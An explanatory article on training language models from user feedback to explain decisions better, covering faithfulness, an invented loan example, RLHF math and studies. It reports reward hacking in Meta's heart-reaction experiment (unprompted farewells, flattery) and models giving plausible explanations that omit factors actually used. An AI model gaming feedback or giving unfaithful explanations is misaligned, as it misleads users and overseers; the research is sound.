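# Training language models on user feedback to explain their decisions better

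## What makes an explanation of a model's decision a good one?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Businesses and public bodies use such models to sort documents, recommend products, screen applications and answer questions. When a person affected by an output asks the model why it gave that output, the explanation is the model's reply, which gives reasons in ordinary language. Developers can train a model to explain its outputs better by using feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or a puzzled follow-up question. Whether this works depends on what "better" means, because the word covers several qualities, and an explanation can have some of them without the others.

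A model's decision may be a classification (this email is spam), a recommendation, a chatbot's answer, or an action by an agent, a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal. Agents are harder to explain because a single step often makes sense only as part of a longer strategy. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that turns the record of an agent's past behaviour into text, which a language model uses to summarise the agent's overall strategy and typical failures. That language model is separate from the agent and plays no part in its decisions, whereas a self-explanation comes from the model that made the decision. That model might have information about the decision that an outsider lacks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where self-explanations helped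 observers predict a model's behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. But a self-explanation need not draw on such information, since a language model can also write fluent reasons for decisions it didn't make.

Explanations also differ in when the model writes them. A chain of thought is reasoning text written before the answer, while a post-hoc explanation is written afterwards. Wang and Atanasova (2025) study the post-hoc kind in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. The model first answers a question, then receives the question again with its answer and writes its reasons. These reasons cannot have influenced the decision. A chain of thought can, so one might expect it to be the more accurate record. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) expected this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, but found no clear difference between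 the two kinds in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. Reasoning text can influence an answer and still leave out something else that influenced it.

### An invented loan case

The following case is invented. A bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and pays 1,080 euros of it towards existing debts, which makes a debt ratio of 36 percent. The model refuses her. An engineer at the bank runs the application again with the postcode deleted and everything else unchanged, and the model approves it. He then restores the postcode and tries debt ratios of 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the model refuses every time. (Each of these reruns is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that shows whether the decision changes with it.) For this applicant the postcode mattered and the debt ratio did not. She asks why the model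 refused her, and might receive any of three explanations:

- **Explanation A:** her debt ratio of 36 percent is too high.
- **Explanation B:** her postcode counted against her.
- **Explanation C:** her debt ratio of 52 percent is too high.

Real models behave like this in a weaker form. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. They looked for attributes that changed the models' decisions but seldom appeared as reasons in their chains of thought. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both chains of thought discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one described it as an insurmountable problem and the other as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither gave religion as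 a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender.

In the loan task, the unmentioned factors had effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points, so such a factor changes the decision in a small share of applications, whereas the invented bank's postcode decides the outcome by itself. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that some of their edits may have changed more than the intended attribute, and that an unmentioned factor can be legitimate. Even with these caveats, the explanations are inadequate, because an applicant whose decision flipped would have read a paragraph about her debts rather than about what changed the decision.

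### Four qualities that can come apart

Most later work takes its terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation of a single decision is faithful to the extent that it names the factors that produced the decision. It is factually correct if its claims about the world are true, regardless of what drove the decision. Its usefulness depends on what the reader wants to do, which for the applicant is to contest the refusal.

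| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Factually correct? | Useful for contesting the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: debt ratio, 36 percent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: postcode | Yes | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| C: debt ratio, 52 percent | No | Yes, to a reader who does not know the figures | No | No |

Explanation A is the troublesome one because its figure matches the applicant's bank statements and banks really use the reason it gives. She may therefore spend two years paying off her debts, apply again, and get the same refusal. With explanation C, she can at least catch the wrong figure, although correcting it will not get her the loan. Explanation B gives her grounds for a complaint, but it reads worse than the other two because refusing someone over a postcode sounds arbitrary.

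Other combinations are possible. If the model had misread the debt ratio as 52 percent and refused for that reason, explanation C would be faithful but false. A true remark about the number of letters in the applicant's surname would be factually correct but neither faithful nor useful. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful or correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly important parts of a text. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who trust the answers whose highlights look sensible will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

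Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible and unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. What people report when someone asks them is plausibility. The loan applicant is in just this position: she can check 36 percent against her own records, but she cannot rerun the model without her postcode. (Some authors, Chen and colleagues among them, count factual correctness as part of plausibility. The two are worth separating here, since a user can often check the first and be misled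 by the second.)

They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more practical to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. Even explanation B is incomplete, since it leaves open which postcodes count against applicants and whether a higher income would have outweighed this postcode.

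Lending law makes similar distinctions. An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away after an automated credit assessment, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This is a standard of usefulness, but explanation A would arguably fail it, since nobody can challenge a factor they have not heard of. The American rules are closer to requiring faithfulness. The official commentary on Regulation B, quoted in CUInsight's *Fair lending obligations and decision-making algorithms*, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022),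 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew this guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not by itself change the underlying regulation.

### Predicting the next decision

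Readers can test whether an explanation helps them predict a model's behaviour, even though they cannot see its reasoning. Simulatability is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's decisions on other inputs. Someone who has read explanation B expects the same finances with a different postcode to lead to approval, which is a good guess, while a reader of explanation A wrongly expects approval at a debt ratio of 20 percent.

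Chen and colleagues asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The model answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that the model would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. Chen and colleagues accept the original explanation as factually correct and coherent, but it would still mislead a reader about how the model answers the second question.

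The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which a human must make the predictions. They point out that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could predict its behavior from reading them. Mayne and colleagues also connect the two, basing their test of faithfulness on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model responds to related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability mainly to measure how useful an explanation is.

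The disagreement matters because an explanation can name the wrong cause and still let a reader make good predictions. Suppose the bank told the applicant that the model had refused her because of her telephone area code. People with that area code mostly live in the same few postcodes, so a reader could predict the model's decisions fairly well from a factor it never used. Only an unusual test case, such as an applicant who has moved house and kept her old number, would expose the error. Simulatability is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but its strength depends on which other inputs the tester chooses.

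### Reinforcement learning and the appeal of users' reactions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score called the reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that turns a heater on or off to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat earns one point only when the temperature is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings. Training makes the choices that earn points more likely, and over many rounds the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. The designer does not program this rule and supplies only the reward.

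A language model's action is a whole reply, and no instrument measures how good a reply is. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate a text. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022, in three steps. Developers first train the language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of replies and train the reward model on them. In the last step, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely while keeping the language model fairly close to where it started. Developers limit the change because the score only approximates what people want. A model trained hard enough to raise the score can learn to write replies that earn a high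 reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which is known as reward hacking.

This recipe doesn't require users. Developers can pay annotators to compare replies, or skip the scoring and train the model to imitate good examples. But good examples of explanations are scarce. Chen and colleagues observe that language models learn to explain by imitating people who explain human decisions. A loan officer asked to write an example explanation for the refused applicant would probably cite the debt ratio, because that is why a loan officer would have refused her. A language model that imitated such examples would learn to write explanation A. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that faithfulness can't be supervised this way, because nobody can write the correct explanation of a decision whose causes nobody knows.

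Users do not know the causes either, but they do not have to write anything, and a popular chatbot has many users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists several reactions that could serve as a training signal: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. It uses a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Few replies get a heart, but hearts are plentiful overall, their meaning is clear, and they correlate with long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction is not the same as understanding, though, and an applicant might well give a heart to a kindly worded version of explanation A.

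Other reactions carry more information because users know what they failed to understand, which neither the developer nor a paid annotator can easily guess. For this reason, *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020) treated explaining as a reinforcement learning task. The explainer chooses each new explanation based on what the listener's further questions show is still unclear. In the experiments, this improved listeners' ability to predict the model. If the applicant replies to explanation A by asking what ratio would have been low enough, she has found the gap in it, and the truthful answer is that no ratio would have been.

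In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rate a question-answering system's answers and describe in their own words what was good or bad about them. A model trained on these comments could write explanations that helped users decide whether an answer was correct. The explanations covered the merits of the answer, which the crowdworkers could see for themselves, but not what had led the system to choose it.

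## How is a model trained on users' reactions to its explanations?

The bank from the loan example could put a thumbs-up button under every explanation and train its model on the clicks. It would follow the method described above, but with users' clicks in place of annotators' preferences and a trial on real applicants at the end. A few formulas describe the reward model and the training that uses it. Applying them to explanations A and B shows how a mild preference among users can lead the model to give the preferred kind of explanation almost every time.

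### Collecting the reactions

Comparisons give the cleanest data. A person chooses between two replies to the same question, so anything unusual about the question or the person affects both replies alike. Paid annotators usually work this way. But a user who asks why the bank refused her loan sees only one explanation, which she may or may not rate. The developer then has to compare a thumbs-up from one conversation with no rating from another.

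In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, researchers at Meta estimated how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the preferred reply was only about 3 percent below that of a model trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. The test probably understates the loss, because the labels still came from people who had compared two replies.

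Written comments and follow-up questions carry more information, but most training methods need a number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one comment that calls a reply redundant but correct and another that calls it compact but full of typos. Both comments might become a score of 0.8. Comments can also mix praise with complaint, or just express a mood. When the loan applicant asks what debt ratio would be low enough, a reward model that treats the question as a sign of confusion records a zero and loses what the applicant asked.

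Luo and colleagues therefore train a model on the comments themselves instead of numerical rewards. Each training example contains a comment, then the question, then the reply that received the comment, so the model learns which replies draw which comments. To get a good reply to a new question, the developer puts a favourable comment before the question. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat methods that use numerical rewards, but it still favours replies that people would praise.

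### Turning reactions into a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a given input and reply. For paired comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of preferences from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers explanation A to explanation B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

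If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of applicants will prefer A. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss for each comparison,

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the reward model scores explanation A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when an applicant picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. The model's scores therefore change most when applicants pick the lower-scored explanation.

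Lambert explains that the formula assumes each item has one underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. That is a strong assumption when people want different things. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chatbot characters over fifteen versions. Three annotators judged the same pairs of replies for how engaging they were. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67 to 71 percent on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at about 60 percent when one randomly chosen annotator supplied the label for each pair. Some loan applicants want grounds for an appeal and others want reassurance, and a single score per explanation blends these preferences.

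Thumbs and hearts need a different loss, because there is no second reply to compare. The reward model predicts the probability p that a user will react, and the developer minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. Suppose the reward model gives an explanation a 20 percent chance of a thumbs-up. The loss is 1.61 if the thumb arrives and 0.22 if it doesn't. To do well on this loss, a reward model must also learn how often people click at all, which depends on the topic, on their mood, and on whether they got the loan.

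### Raising the score while limiting drift

The developer now trains the language model to write explanations with high scores, and charges it for moving away from where it started. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here x is the input, y is the explanation, π is the probabilities that the model in training assigns to different explanations, and π_ref is those probabilities before training. The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up writing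 one high-scoring reply over and over.

For any one input, this trade-off has a known best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

The new probability of an explanation is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by the sum of these products over all possible explanations so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the bank's model initially writes explanation A half the time and explanation B the other half, and A's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the share of A rises to 73 percent, which is also the share of applicants who prefer it. With β = 0.5, the odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model writes A 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.25, the odds are about 55 to 1 and the model writes A 98 percent of the time, so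 only about 2 percent of applicants would get B, although about a quarter prefer it.

The result also depends on the model's starting probabilities. A model that has learned from loan officers' examples might write explanation B only once in a hundred refusals. If the bank then found a reward that put B one point ahead, B would rise to 7 percent at β = 0.5 and 36 percent at β = 0.25. A model that never writes B would never learn to, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The bank would first have to train it on examples of explanations that mention postcodes.

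Luo and colleagues' method trains the model toward the same formula. They show that asking for replies that match a favourable comment is equivalent to setting β to 1 and using the logarithm of the probability that a reply draws that comment as the reward. If explanation A draws "clear and convincing" 2.7 times as often as B, its share again rises from 50 to 73 percent. Keeping the words of the feedback gives the model more information about what users liked, but users' judgement still determines which explanations are favoured.

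According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and many developers no longer use them. The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a reward model trained on those ratings may score an explanation very inaccurately if it is unlike any that users have rated. A program that checks a sum is still accurate when the solution is unfamiliar.

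### PPO, GRPO and DPO

A language model can write too many texts for anyone to compute the best solution directly, so developers train the model toward it in small steps. Three algorithms are widely used for this.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the language model write an explanation and compares its reward with the reward that a second network, the critic, predicted at each point in the text. If the result was better than predicted, training makes those words more likely, and if it was worse, less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the limit on each update that gives the method its name. Once a word's probability has moved in the desired direction by a set proportion, such as 20 percent, moving it further does not improve the training objective until the model has written new text.

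Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the model in training. The language model writes several explanations for the same case, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. Suppose the model writes four explanations of the refusal, three like A that earn 1 point and one like B that earns 0, for an average of 0.75. Each A is then 0.58 standard deviations above the average and B is 1.73 below it, so training shifts the model away from B.

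Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best solution so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward sum over all possible explanations cancels, which leaves a loss that the developer can compute straight from a list of comparisons:

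$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising this loss raises the likelihood of the chosen explanation relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence. The method is much simpler to run than PPO, but in this form it needs pairs of explanations, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one.

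The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. Nie and colleagues found that GRPO did 1.5 percent better than a version of DPO that generates fresh replies during training, on a measure of how regularly people used the chatbot. Using recent conversations with the latest model as training prompts, instead of conversations with older versions, brought a similar gain on that measure. It also increased use by 10.6 percent among people who used the chatbot at all.

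### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes the whole process for Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. The researchers first checked which reaction best predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A ten-point rise in the percentage of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up. This is a correlation, and people who like the chatbot may both click hearts and come back.

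The reward model read up to ten turns of a conversation and predicted the probability that the user would put a heart on the last reply. Users put hearts on about 0.1 percent of messages, so a model trained on ordinary traffic could be right 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore built a training set of one million examples, 10 percent of them with hearts. At the usual rate, it takes about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts, so a developer would need roughly that much traffic to build a similar set.

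Before training with the reward model, the researchers tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live, which is high even for ten data points. But nobody had trained those versions to raise this score, and a model trained to raise it can produce replies that the earlier versions seldom wrote.

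The researchers combined the heart score with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The language model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the best-scoring one. They did this for about 10,000 steps, with a KL penalty. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

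| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The gains are relative to a very low base. A 28 percent rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The evidence for that gain is much stronger than for the 9.7 percent gain, which only just reaches statistical significance. The significance calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

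The training mainly changed the tone of replies, which became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Farewells increased because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations when the user wasn't leaving, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied with a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also used closing questions, such as how else they could help, about half as often as the baseline.

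This is reward hacking. The researchers limited it by giving hearts a small weight, but they did not find a way to eliminate it. They suggested that future training should count the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high.

The experiment covered whole chatbot replies of every kind, not just explanations of decisions, so it does not measure how training on hearts would affect explanations. But although users often gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. If the bank's reward model had the same weakness, it might score explanation C, with its invented debt ratio of 52 percent, about as highly as explanation A.

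### Ranking with thumbs instead of training on them

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with users' reactions and took their main reward from trained annotators. They also built models that predicted several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. In a small study, those two predictions agreed well with the annotators' preferences, but the researchers judged them unsuitable for direct optimisation, citing four biases.

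Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it later, on the final answer. The predictor therefore scores long answers higher than questions. This would be a problem for the bank, since a good explanation might begin with a question about whether the applicant wants to appeal or apply again.

The next bias, which led to the farewells, is that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among thank-yous and good wishes. Training on them rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy problem that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT.

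The remaining two come from the conversation around a reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict thumbs up or down fairly well from the kind of conversation alone. It can also use signs of how satisfied the user was in earlier turns. These cues affect the scores of all possible next replies equally, so they don't favour any one of them. But a reward model that relies on them has learned little about what makes one reply better than another, so the differences between its scores for those replies are largely accidental, and training amplifies them.

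The researchers became more cautious after the project's twelfth version failed. On conversations from user traffic, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. On internal test conversations, it preferred them only 43.7 percent of the time. When the version went live, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The researchers now treat a very high win rate as a warning and try to keep it below 65 percent.

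They still use the thumbs ratings, but only to help rank candidate replies. For each prompt, they pick the most suitable of several models and have it write a number of replies. The reward model scores these, and the best one becomes a training example for the next version if its score is high enough. The predicted thumbs-up and the predicted continuation also count in the ranking. This optimizes less strongly for thumbs-up, since ranking can only pick from replies that the models already write. Ranking alone is probably not enough protection, though, since Meta's experiment with hearts also picked the best of four replies and produced the farewells after thousands of rounds. The protection seems to come from running few rounds and giving another score the most weight.

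The high correlations in both projects are compatible with these failures, because a score can predict users' reactions to ordinary replies very well and still be a bad thing to maximise.

### When the rated text is an explanation

A user who gives an explanation a thumbs-down may dislike the explanation or the decision it explains. A refused applicant, for example, may dislike any explanation of the refusal. Meta's heart predictor had a related problem. It gave low scores to replies that rightly declined a request, because users seldom reward refusals. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

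How much damage this does depends on whether the training can change the decision. Suppose applicants score every explanation of a refusal two points lower than they otherwise would. If the decision is already final, A and B each lose two points and A is still one point ahead. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best solution. GRPO also removes the shared amount when it subtracts the group's average. The applicants' anger about the refusal therefore has no effect on the training, but their preference for the better-sounding explanation still raises A to 88 percent at β = 0.5.

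Suppose the model writes the decision and the explanation as one reply, the reward applies to the whole reply, and an approval scores two points more than a refusal of the same application. Under the formula with β = 0.5, a model that approved half of such applications before training would approve 98 percent of them afterward. The bank would then be lending to almost everybody, so it should settle the decision first and reward only the explanation. If one model does both jobs, training on explanations could still change its decisions, because it adjusts the same weights that produce them. The engineer would therefore have to rerun old applications after training and check that the outcomes had not changed.

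The shared amount cancels only if a refusal lowers every explanation's score equally, which is doubtful. An applicant angry about the refusal may accept the 36 percent figure as a fact about her finances but take the mention of her postcode as an insult. Another might welcome explanation B because it gives her grounds for a complaint. In both cases the refusal changes which explanation the applicant prefers, and subtracting an average does not remove that effect.

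Ratings of single explanations have another problem, similar to the uneven balance of reactions that Nie and colleagues found between kinds of conversation. If approved applicants click thumbs-up on nearly anything and refused applicants on nearly nothing, a reward model can predict the clicks from the decision alone. Asking refused applicants to compare two explanations of the same refusal would help, but it would be awkward for the bank because it would show them that the bank has two different accounts of why it refused them.

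The applicant gives explanation A a thumbs-up within minutes, but the reaction that would best expose its error comes two years later, when she has paid off her debts and the bank refuses her again. Meta's researchers warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than heart reactions, and by then few banks would connect her complaint to the model's explanation. The engineer's rerun without the postcode would expose the error the same day, but it is a test of the model's behaviour, and users' reactions don't contain its result.

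## What can users judge in an explanation, and what has their feedback improved?

The loan applicant can still judge whether she understood the explanation, whether it addressed her question, and whether it gave too much or too little detail. She would also notice if it wrongly gave her income as 2,000 euros.

Users can judge some qualities only in part. The applicant can see that explanation A advises her to pay off debt, but not whether doing so would get her the loan, because that depends on what drove the decision. She can judge relevance only in general, because she knows that lenders generally look at debts but not whether hers affected this refusal. She can catch a false statement only if it concerns something she knows about. She would spot a wrong income, but she might well accept an invented figure for the average debt ratio of approved applicants.

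If readers cannot see what drove a decision, their approval of an explanation may be a poor guide to how the model will behave on the next case. Researchers can measure how well approval predicts that behavior.

### Approval and prediction

In 2023, Chen and colleagues began this line of research by testing how often explanations mislead readers about the model's next answer, as in the Casablanca example, and whether people's ratings predict which explanations will mislead.

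They started with yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a public set of questions that take several steps of general knowledge to answer. A model answered each question and explained its answer. Language models then wrote about ten further questions that the explanation seemed to bear on. Crowdworkers read the explanation and judged what answer it implied for each of these, if any. They could fill gaps with common sense, so an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks implies that pigs can. If the explanation implied no answer, the researchers dropped the question. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model really gave the implied answer:

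$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right].$$

Here C* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in bold is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

The bank engineer's four reruns can serve as the further questions. Explanation A implies a refusal at a debt ratio of 50 percent, an approval at 20 percent, and a refusal with the postcode deleted, since the debts are unchanged. It implies nothing definite at 30 percent, so that rerun is not counted. The model refused the application at 50 percent and at 20 percent, and approved it without the postcode. One of Explanation A's three predictions is therefore right, a precision of 33 percent. Explanation B implies a refusal at 50 percent and an approval without the postcode, and nothing definite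 for the other two reruns. Both predictions are right, so its precision is 100 percent.

An explanation can achieve high precision by committing to very little, so Chen and colleagues also measured generality. This is one minus the average similarity between the questions for which an explanation implies an answer:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(x', x'')\right],$$

where α measures how alike two questions are, for instance by the words they share. The claim that people don't eat meat has implications for more varied questions than the claim that Muslims don't eat pork, so it is more general. In the results, generality and precision had almost no correlation, so explanations that covered more ground were neither more nor less reliable.

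Average precision on StrategyQA was 79.8 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. GPT-4's explanations scored about five points higher than GPT-3.5's. On a second task, in which the models guessed which of two replies people preferred, precision was 89 percent, although the models made more mistakes on that task. A model's explanations are thus not always more reliable on tasks it does well. To check that their test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

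They then compared precision with approval. For each question, people rated the factual correctness and coherence of four explanations, two from each of two models, with one written before the answer and one after. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), so the explanations people liked were no better for predicting the model's answers. Raters agreed with each other to some extent, with a correlation of 0.388 between their scores, so careless rating does not explain the result.

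This is close to the comparison made in training, where a method such as GRPO ranks several explanations of the same case, although the four explanations here came from two models rather than one. If ratings don't favour the more precise explanation, training on them does not reward precision. Chen and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, and they did not train a model to test it. The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.012. Only about six in ten of the further questions remained, so each explanation's precision was measured from roughly six yes/no outcomes, and that much noise can hide a weak relationship. The result is therefore better evidence that the relationship is weak than that there is none.

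### What newer tests found

The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would predict the model without reading the explanation. Two papers from 2026 make this comparison, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers first saw only the original question and the model's answer, then also saw its explanation. The follow-up questions came from three language models and four kinds of deliberate change based on pragmatics, the study of how people take meaning from context.

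| How the question changed | Correct predictions without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed (France has a president, not a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
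| A quantity changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, which seems too strong, because two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could be due to chance. The kind of question affected volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanation did. On lightly reworded questions, volunteers did well by assuming that the model would repeat its answer, so an explanation could add little.

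The volunteers also wrote down how they reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they named a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One volunteer read about programmes that give free lunches to eligible pupils and used this to predict whether the model would say that few students are guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations misled people with a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, a volunteer concluded that the model would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how readers can abandon a correct first guess.

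Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each changed case was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. (They built the moral dilemmas, one of the seven datasets, separately.) Five language models predicted the answers, with and without the explanation. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

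$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 80 percent with one, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, which is an NSG of 33 percent. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with NSGs of 11 to 37 percent and accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. No explanation could raise NSG to 100 percent, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness limits NSG to 78 percent for Qwen3-32B, whose measured NSG was 36 percent.

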